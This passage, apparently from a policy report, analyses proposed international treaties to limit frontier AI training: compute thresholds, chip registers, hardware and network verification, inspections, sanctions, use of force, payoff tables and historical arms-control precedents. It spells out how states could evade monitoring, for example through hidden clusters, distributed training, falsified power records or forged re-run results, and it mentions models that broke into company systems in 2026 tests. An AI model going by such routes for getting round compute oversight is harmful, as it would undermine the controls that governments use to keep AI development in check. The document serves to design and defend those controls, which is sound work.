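| Existing models above the main limit | Banned | Allowed on monitored chips |
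| Chips | Governments report large concentrations | Clusters above 16 H100s go to declared facilities |
| Research | No general limits | Some research banned or monitored |
| International agency | Left to later negotiations | Set up by the agreement |

Miotti's treaty is stricter about existing models because it would prohibit people from possessing or using systems above its upper limit on computing power. On a plain reading, this would outlaw GPT-4 and almost every leading model since. The treaty would also ban human-level AI, however little computing power it took to build. Governments would review the upper limit at least once a year to keep up with better algorithms.

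His text is looser in other respects. It counts only 32-bit operations, which are relatively precise, but developers now do most of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so a developer could argue that hardly any of its operations counted. Scher and colleagues close this gap by also counting lower-precision operations.

Miotti also leaves the enforcement agency to future "good-faith negotiations". In the NPT, the nuclear powers made a similar promise to negotiate on disarmament, and more than 50 years later all five still have nuclear weapons. A treaty that depends on inspections seems much safer if it sets up the inspection agency itself.

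### Who would be in charge?

Under the agreement that Scher and his co-authors drafted, the United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could add members later. A technical body would run the system day to day. Its director could tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and either country could veto it. Other countries could join the agreement and suggest amendments but not vote on them.

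American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve, in person, every training run above 10^22 operations. A run of that size is small by current standards, enough to train a model with a billion parameters on about 1.7 trillion tokens. A Chinese inspector could therefore block a project at an American university, and an American inspector could block one in France.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of the institute's leaders. It has the same limits but shares power more widely. An International Superintelligence Agency would answer to a conference of all the parties and a council made up of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected countries. Most decisions would need only a majority. A developer could go ahead if the agency had not responded or asked for more time within 30 days.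 Smaller countries would probably find this division of power fairer, but the United States and China would have to accept that other countries could outvote them on a technology that both consider vital to their security.

### Would the limits still be enough?

Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 operations because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and models of that size seemed safe with the algorithms of 2025. They could leave existing models in use because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that those models could contribute much to building superintelligence.

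That second assumption is now harder to defend. An agreement that took effect now would leave in use the models that broke into real companies' systems during the 2026 tests, and developers already use AI in their own research. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model can cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, governments will have to control how people run it as well as how they train it. Inspectors would then need to know what each model was doing, not just whether a data centre was training a new one. The researchers say such controls would be more invasive and might eventually be impossible to verify.

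The length of the halt is also disputed. Scher and colleagues would lift it only once researchers had been solving alignment problems for years and governments could prevent misuse. People who think that AI can soon do most alignment research, or that the risk of extinction is very small, will see the halt as decades of lost medical and scientific progress. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable in any other industry, and that the first AI systems able to do alignment research might be impossible to trust.

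A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters before leaving. This is much stricter than the NPT, which requires only three months' notice and a statement of reasons.

Scher and colleagues (2026) still acknowledge, in the version published in July 2026, that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist. For that reason, their 2025 draft sketches a gradual route to it. American and Chinese leaders would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals and other essential services. The two countries would then set up secure communication channels, share confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems, and give advance notice of large training runs. They would test inspection methods while negotiating the limits, before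 bringing the full agreement into force. Neither country would have to give up a model or a chip in the first two stages, so the two governments could begin before agreeing on how dangerous superintelligence would be.

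## How would treaty breaches be detected and punished?

Governments that agreed to limit AI training would check on one another mainly by tracking AI chips. Training a frontier model also takes algorithms, data and electricity, but algorithms and data are easy to copy and hide, and electricity has many other uses. AI chips are specialised and expensive, and developers need thousands of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats verification as a kind of accounting. If inspectors know where the chips are and can trace nearly all of their use to permitted work, little computing power could have gone into training a secret model.

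Breaches would also be easier to detect because so few companies make the chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow new chips from a handful of factories. Taiwan's disputed status would complicate this, but Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips. Inspectors would also need access to China's growing chip industry.

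### How few chips could break the limits?

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement bans training runs above 10^24 operations, requires approval above 10^22, and leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Suppose that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. Together they perform

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15

operations a second. They would reach 10^22 operations in 10^22 / (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^6 seconds, or about 18 days. Reaching 10^24 would take a hundred times as long, about five years.

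Scher and colleagues' estimates of a week and two years are shorter because they assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation of the chips. On either set of estimates, the owner of a small cluster could secretly do training that needs approval, but banned training would take about two years or more.

Slightly larger clusters are a more serious problem. The times below use the same assumptions as the calculation above, and the outward signs come mostly from Koopmanschap and Barten.

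| Chips | Time to 10^22 | Time to 10^24 | Outward signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | None |
| 100 | 3 days | 9 to 10 months | None; the cluster fits in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | A large cooling plant on a small building; 10 megawatts of power |

A treaty whose inspectors could find only the largest sites would miss clusters able to break the main limit within a month.

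### Finding the chips

The draft's first method is a register, updated every 90 days, in which each government would list the type, number, location and, where possible, serial numbers of the chips in every cluster above the 16-chip limit. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, so that nobody could report chips as scrap and then repair them.

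A register can reveal chips that disappear between the factory and the data centre. Governments could set one up for new chips with existing methods, but chips already in use are harder to register. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

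A register exposes the location and size of data centres, including military ones, and an enemy could use it as a list of targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Inspections can confirm the entries in a register. Large data centres are easy to recognise from the inside, so inspectors need no new technology to find the chips, though they can't see what the chips are computing. Inspectors may also learn about a site's layout and security. Governments would worry about this most at sites used by their armed forces and intelligence agencies, and the draft allows less intrusive checks there.

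The draft also provides for challenge inspections of suspected secret sites. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and each country would face at most 20 visits a year. But the United States and China would both have to approve every visit, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The procedure is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members requested no challenge inspections in its first 25 years.

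Satellites need no such permission, and using them exposes little that a rival couldn't already photograph. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a test in which a program looked for data centres in satellite images. The program found all the sites in the sample that used more than 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. This is only one study, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

Electricity records can help inspectors find hidden data centres, because a data centre draws nearly constant power day and night. Aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines do too, and the United States has at least 137 such mines. Inspectors could visit every unexplained site that uses 10 megawatts, but a site with 100 chips uses about as much power as an ordinary mid-sized business, and there are millions of those. The records also show how much power factories and military bases use, and a government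 hiding a data centre could falsify the records. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government actively concealed it.

### Checking what the chips are doing

The draft would let people keep using existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish this use from the training of new ones. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that a government could make the two hard to tell apart or split a large training job among several innocent-looking data centres. One possible remedy is to limit the fast connections between chips that large training runs depend on. They consider this promising, and it could probably be done with existing technology, but it has many drawbacks.

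A more ambitious idea is to build verification into the chips themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. The second processor could certify that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. If someone opened the case, the device would erase the secret key it uses to sign certificates.

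In principle this gives inspectors the most information and exposes the fewest secrets, but governments couldn't rely on it yet. Baker and colleagues note that in 2024 Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable security features. A flaw in the chip itself usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take two to five years to develop, plus more time to build or refit the chips.

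Inspectors could instead attach separate devices, called network taps, to the cables between chips. The taps would record a sample of the data, which inspectors could compare with what the operator claimed to be doing. Operators could add some versions to existing data centres, but capturing all the traffic would require changes to the hardware next to the chips. Taps could also expose a company's code and data unless both sides trusted the device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway to solve the trust problem, but so far it is only a schematic design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that most of the mechanisms best suited to treaty verification likewise still need research or are speculative, while those available now are of limited use for a treaty.

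Another way to catch a false declaration is to repeat some of the work. The developer hands over its code, its data and copies of the model saved during training. Inspectors choose short stretches at random, run them again on computers they trust, and check that the results roughly match. If a fraction x of the stretches is false and the inspectors repeat k of them, their chance of catching at least one is

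1 − (1 − x)^k

If 5 per cent of the stretches are false and 60 chosen at random are repeated, the chance of catching at least one false stretch is 1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95 per cent. This assumes that repeating a false stretch always exposes it. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to forge results that pass, and tests to prevent this are incomplete.

Re-running a company's work would expose its most valuable secrets, including the model's weights. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this in a jointly guarded facility. The inspectors would supply the computers, and the country under inspection would control what left the building, ideally only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail".

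An operator might describe some of its work truthfully and leave the rest out. Power meters and other sensors could show whether a data centre had done more work than its operator declared, but they are imprecise. If the margin of error at a site with 100,000 chips were 5 per cent, the operator could use the equivalent of 5,000 chips for undeclared work, enough to reach 10^24 operations in about six days.

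### People who might talk

Large AI projects also involve many people, any of whom might reveal a breach. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, excluding many of the people who build and maintain data centres. Inspectors could interview employees and look for inconsistencies, or offer them a safe way to report what they knew. The parties could agree on a narrow list of questions to protect trade secrets. Employees could reveal any kind of breach, from hidden chips to forged records. Governments could begin setting up interviews and reporting channels almost immediately.

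The draft would void confidentiality agreements that prevent people from reporting breaches, and offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. It leaves out cash rewards, which some governments might see as paying their citizens to defect. Nobody knows how well these measures would work against a state that chose a small, loyal team and watched it closely. Such a team could become even smaller as AI takes over more of the work.

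Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers. One relies on security features in the chips, a second on network taps, and a third on sensors and re-running declared work. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence agencies, which have often alerted the IAEA to nuclear violations. Each layer is meant to be able to verify compliance on its own. The scheme uses satellite images and searches for hidden sites only as supplements, because a determined government could get around them.

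The layers of detection add less protection if they share a weakness. If whistleblowers, interviews and spies each had an independent 50 per cent chance of exposing a secret project, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.5^3 = 87.5 per cent. But a small, loyal team could evade all three. The technical layers would be a better safeguard against such a team, but they are also the ones that need years of work.

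The scheme is also poorly matched to the strictest treaty, drafted by Scher and colleagues. Baker and colleagues designed the scheme to detect thousands of chips working for several months, but two thousand chips working for two months would perform about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the draft treaty's limit. The scheme seems much better suited to a treaty that regulates the largest developers than to one that bans everything above 10^24 operations.

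### Scattered training and better algorithms

Someone who wanted to avoid inspectors might divide training among small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that training spread over sites within the draft's 16-chip limit could break its ban on runs above 10^24 operations. The main defences would be chip registers, whistleblowers and inspections. A scattered project needs more chips in total than a concentrated one, so a good register would be more likely to reveal that chips were missing.

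Better algorithms would gradually weaken all these methods. If compute needs fall threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years (3^2.5 ≈ 16) to maintain the same control. Soon afterwards, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites work by Puri showing that models well below the usual thresholds can already pose serious risks, and that lowering the thresholds to catch them would disrupt a lot of harmless research and business.

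Baker and colleagues accept that verification can't hold back a capability forever. They would use it to oversee the most advanced models while governments prepared defences against those models' abilities, before the abilities became cheap. Scher and colleagues doubt that defences would be enough. They think at least one new technology will very likely be catastrophically dangerous and too difficult to defend against, with biological weapons as a possible example. Their draft would instead restrict research that makes training more efficient, to try to keep the abilities from becoming cheap.

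### Policing research

Research on better algorithms can require very little computing power. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, and its largest model was trained on eight chips in three and a half days. Satellites and power meters would not have detected an experiment that small. Yet Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about seven, which is nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

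Inspectors would have to watch researchers. Under the draft, an international office would decide which research to ban and which only to monitor. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track where they were employed, and place auditors inside organisations likely to do banned research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Following the top few hundred seems feasible, but it would be much harder to notice a few unknown researchers working on a new approach with ordinary computers.

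Enforcement would severely restrict scientific freedom. Researchers might have to explain unpublished ideas to a foreign government, and could be punished for publishing or teaching them. The boundary between permitted and banned research would also be unclear, because a technique that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general-purpose one. Cautious scientists would probably avoid permitted work near the boundary. The office could also redraw it as the field changed, making careers and long projects hard to plan. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might consider treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

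They acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that governments could misuse the power to track scientists. But they argue that an unrestricted race could give a handful of people control of superintelligence, which would threaten freedom more than the treaty would. They also cite gentler precedents. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to avoid certain dangerous genetic experiments, and from 1994 an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. Both depended largely on scientists' cooperation, which would be harder to get from AI researchers who think the danger is exaggerated.

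### From questions to sanctions

Much of the evidence of a breach would be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest responding in steps, first requesting an explanation, then moving to closer inspection, a temporary shutdown of the suspect chips and partial penalties. Under the draft agreement, an accused government would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could order the government to give up chips, or it could call for sanctions or recommend force.

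Cutting off a violator's supply of chips is the most natural penalty, because the treaty would already control who could buy them. This would work against most countries, but only slowly, since a violator could keep using the chips it had. It would be less effective against China, which makes some of its own chips. Trade penalties and sanctions have a mixed record. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in 2015 after years of sanctions, but sanctions have not made North Korea give up its nuclear weapons.

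The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, would also be the hardest to punish. Each could veto the council's decisions, so the council could not penalize either without its consent. To punish a breach by the other, each would have to rely on what it could do directly.

### Sabotage and force

Scher and colleagues' draft allows any member to take "protective actions" if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Members should try sanctions and other pressure first, except in an emergency. A government that used force would have to state publicly what it was attacking, why, and what would make it stop. It could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The council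 would review each action afterwards.

The provision could start the kind of war the treaty is meant to prevent. A government might mistake a cryptocurrency mine for a secret AI project, or falsely claim that it is one. The draft also allows attacks on countries outside the treaty, which would not be bound by the promise not to retaliate. The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense.

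Scher and colleagues reply that governments will use force if they believe their survival is at stake, regardless of any treaty. They argue that writing the rules down would warn potential violators and limit abuse, and that a credible threat would not need to be carried out. The precedents they cite include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Petrie and colleagues offer some support for the first claim, warning that even without a treaty, a country might attack a rival to stop it from gaining a decisive lead in AI.

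The reply is partly reasonable, but the precedents are weaker than they look because Iran had no nuclear weapons. A strike on a Chinese or American data centre could lead to nuclear war, and the threat of one is a poor deterrent if nobody dares to carry it out. However, the draft's low training limit reduces the pressure to strike quickly. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could break the limit in three days, before the accused government had to explain itself, but the resulting model would have used less training compute than DeepSeek-V3. The same cluster would need more than nine months to reach 10^26 operations, which would leave time for inspections and negotiation. This margin would shrink as algorithms improved.

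Some alternatives would make bombing data centres less necessary. Scher and colleagues mention that the United States and China could install off-switches in each other's data centres, or put important clusters in third countries that could seize them. Several governments could also share control of the offline licences that keep chips running. Refusing to renew a licence would stop a violator without killing anyone, and the chips could start again once the dispute was settled. But shared control would give foreign governments power over computers that businesses and hospitals depended on, and it would work only if the violator couldn't disable the licence locks on the chips.

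## Would rival states sign a treaty and keep it?

Governments would not want to rely on air strikes and off-switches very often. A treaty would last only if the United States and China each thought it was better off complying, and game theory offers a simple way to work out when they would.

Suppose each country can either hold back from building the most powerful AI or race to build it. Each cell below gives the American result first and the Chinese result second, and higher numbers are better. The numbers are invented. Here, each country would most like to race while the other holds back:

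| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose the United States and China each score the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is therefore better whatever China does, and China faces the same choice. Both countries race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone doesn't solve it because each country gains by breaking its word even if it trusts the other to keep its own.

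Now suppose that racing also brings a 10 per cent chance that people lose control of the AI, and that this would cost each country 20 points whoever built it. The expected cost is 0.1 × 20 = 2 points, which both countries lose whenever either one races:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| US races | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each country now does better by holding back if it expects the other to hold back, but it should still race if it expects the other to race. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1 and racing is worth 2q, so the United States should hold back if q is more than a half.

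With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once the chance of losing control passes 5 per cent. Much of the dispute over treaties is about this chance. Someone who puts it at 1 per cent will expect both countries to cheat, while someone who puts it at 20 per cent will think the countries mainly need a way to trust each other.

Verification helps in both games. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of catching a secret project and the penalty is worth 3 points. Cheating on a country that holds back is then worth 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, which is less than the 3 points for complying. Inspections and penalties could therefore make a treaty work even between governments that think AI is safe. In the assurance game, early detection lets the honest country respond before it falls far behind. If this raised its result from −1 to −0.5, it would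 do better to comply as long as it thought the chance of the other country complying was above a third, instead of above half.

The tables leave out the important possibility that a government expecting to win a race would prefer it to mutual restraint. Such a government would gain nothing from a treaty. This seems close to the current American view.

### What governments want

President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, that he would block any "globalist regulation" of AI, which he called "almost completely good" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American developers to keep their lead, and that he thought China was probably many years behind in chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI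 decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

The two governments have nevertheless agreed on some small steps. At a September summit in Washington, they decided to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Bessent later said they also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

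These steps require so little of either country that both could agree to them even in a prisoner's dilemma. The incident channel could still build some trust, and it resembles the early steps that Scher and colleagues suggest on the way to a full treaty. But by mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). Trump and Xi also left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved in Shenzhen (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They expected to meet again in Miami in December.

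Xi has been more favourable to international rules. In Shenzhen he asked the United States to coordinate on AI safety and help keep the technology under human control, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. China has also founded its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on July 16, 2026. The agreement's stated aim is to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

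The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is outside the UN system, and its first members included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia (Caixin Global, 2026). A council makes the decisions and a secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. By November 9 it had 38 founding members, and China had been the first to ratify. A Foreign Ministry spokesman said it would focus on practical cooperation and on building skills and capacity in developing countries (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*).

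These aims are useful but have little to do with limiting frontier developers. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, discusses the organisation in the context of the contest to set global norms for AI. China could gain a lot of influence over those norms without letting a foreign inspector into a data centre, so its enthusiasm for global governance is only weak evidence that it would accept a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted.

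The European Union is the most willing of the large economies to make binding rules. It passed the AI Act and was the first to ratify the Council of Europe's convention. It also has less to lose from a limit on frontier training, because the leading developers are American and Chinese. But the AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, so even the EU has not accepted outside control in the area where rival states would find it hardest to accept.

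Many smaller countries are less worried about losing a race than about being shut out of the technology. Barbados hosted an AI safety summit in Bridgetown in November, where its prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants supported an international effort to keep frontier models under human control. They also wanted governments, businesses and philanthropies to provide shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

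Developing countries would see a treaty that only restricted chips as a way of keeping them dependent. Belfield proposes rewarding countries that join with access to chips. That could work, but the Shanghai organisation offers developing countries help without asking them to adopt his safety rules first.

### The appeals of 2026

Some of the strongest pressure for an agreement has come from inside the industry. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to ask the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Asking for the tools first was sensible, because a government can support research on verification without deciding whether it will ever want a slowdown. In September, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for a slowdown in AI development, while others,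 including Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, wanted to continue at full speed (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)).

On November 9, six countries, among them France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and, "where appropriate", outside testing. The text has no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A government can't enforce a promise made by a company in another country, so without the American and Chinese governments the Paris Call depends almost entirely on the companies' goodwill.

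In Bridgetown on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for that oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common ways to evaluate and verify the risks of frontier systems, and that companies must be accountable too (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

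The UN Secretary-General can't make governments negotiate, and he leaves office at the end of December. When he spoke, the UN had not yet chosen his successor, who would have to pursue his deadline. The AFP report in The Express Tribune called international regulation of AI "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead.

The talks on autonomous weapons are a discouraging example of how slowly the UN usually moves. On November 21, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing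 to a treaty* (2026).

### Would a treaty come too late?

Governments can move much faster when the main powers want an agreement. In July 1963, American, Soviet and British negotiators took less than two weeks to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It took effect that October. Earlier talks had gone on for years, largely because the two sides could not agree on inspections for underground tests. The negotiators avoided that dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty.

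An AI treaty could begin in the same way, with whatever the parties can already verify. Researchers at the University of Cambridge reviewed 714 international policy documents for the *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026) and similarly concluded that countries should cooperate in particular domains without waiting for a comprehensive agreement. However, the subjects that are easiest to cover may not be the dangerous ones. The United States and the Soviet Union went on testing nuclear weapons underground, and their arsenals kept growing.

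The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals is a better model for a technology that keeps changing. Governments agreed on a general convention in March 1985 and signed the protocol in September 1987. It took effect in January 1989, less than four years after the convention was agreed. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, it would fall more than 60-fold in that time. A training limit that negotiators chose at the start would be far too loose by the time it took effect.

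The Montreal Protocol lets its members tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without asking every national legislature to ratify the change. Members aim for consensus, but a large enough majority can bind everyone. The original text required rich countries to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the 1990s. By 1992, members had agreed that rich countries should stop producing them by 1996. An AI treaty with a similar procedure could lower its compute limits as algorithms improved, although the United States and China might refuse to join if other countries could outvote them.

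The Montreal Protocol was also easier to agree on than an AI treaty would be. Cass Sunstein explains in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that, by the American government's estimates, the United States would have gained from cutting ozone-depleting chemicals even if no other country had, so it was in neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes, whereas nobody has a safe substitute for superintelligence that would give a government the same military advantage.

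### When a member cheats

The worst precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union helped write it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, finally admitted the truth in 1992.

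The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Countries later negotiated a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose American secrets without catching cheats. Governments would have similar worries about inspections of AI data centres.

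This is strong evidence against an AI treaty that relies on trust. The United States could tolerate cheating on biological weapons because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed. A country that thought superintelligence would decide the balance of power would not accept the same risk, so an AI treaty would need much better verification from the start.

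Treaties have a better record where outsiders could check compliance. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11* that air measurements showed rising emissions of a chemical that the Montreal Protocol had banned. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. However, the cheats were probably businesses, and the government gave up little by stopping them. Scientists also cannot detect AI training by measuring the air.

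The Non-Proliferation Treaty has had successes and failures. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty is only partly responsible, since American and Soviet allies had other reasons not to build bombs. Iraq, a member, hid a large weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991, and many countries then accepted more intrusive inspections. Inspectors found in 1992 that North Korea's plutonium samples did not match its declaration, but other governments could not agree on a response that stopped it, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

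Detecting violations doesn't remove the prisoner's dilemma shown in the payoff tables unless there is also an effective penalty. An AI treaty would have this problem with the United States and China.

China would also have reasons to doubt American promises. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, even though inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. A president can often withdraw from an agreement more easily than Congress can approve one. Ng reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029, so that assurance would cover little of a treaty meant to last decades.

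### Who would gain from a freeze?

American critics worry that a treaty would give away their country's lead, while Chinese officials could reasonably worry that it would make the lead permanent. Both could be right. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, American companies would keep their better models but could no longer use their larger supply of chips to train new ones. China would be stuck with weaker models but would no longer risk falling further behind.

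Countries have sometimes accepted an unequal arrangement and later abandoned it. In 1922 Japan agreed to limit its largest warships to three-fifths of the American or British tonnage. Many of its naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave the treaty. The NPT has lasted much longer, although it recognises only five states as nuclear powers. It offered other members help with peaceful nuclear energy, and many of them had American or Soviet protection. China denounced the NPT as discriminatory and joined only in 1992, even though it was one of the five.

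An American government might therefore have to offer China something, such as access to more advanced chips, in return for accepting a lower position. That would be hard to reconcile with current American policy. The Commerce Department tightened the chip restrictions again in the week of the Shenzhen summit, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power (AsiaOne). These restrictions may slow Chinese developers, but they also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which would make later limits harder to verify and sanctions less effective.

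A final objection is that a treaty would concentrate power in the governments that ran it. A council on which only the United States and China could vote would do that. Guterres has warned that a handful of countries and companies hold too much power over AI. An unrestricted race could concentrate power even more, but that might not reassure a country with no vote.

The Montreal Protocol dealt with a milder version of this problem. It gave developing countries ten extra years to meet the original limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, and from 1990 rich countries paid into a fund to help them switch to alternatives. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's executive committee. The protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Every UN member eventually joined.

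A similar fund could pay for the regional chip pools that the Bridgetown participants want. At $30,000 each, 10,000 H100s would cost $300 million, excluding buildings and electricity. That is less than a tenth of what the ozone fund has spent since 1990. But a pool that size could exceed the draft treaty's training limit in about three days, so the countries sharing it would have to let inspectors monitor it. They would probably resent this less if the United States and China accepted the same inspections.

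## What could a compulsory ethics board do inside an AI company?

Even a treaty with inspectors would leave most decisions about each model to the company that builds it. An ethics board could influence those decisions from inside, starting when the company chooses what to research. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, in *How to design an AI ethics board*, define one as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". It usually advises the company's directors, who set strategy and can replace the chief executive, but a committee of directors can also serve as the ethics board.

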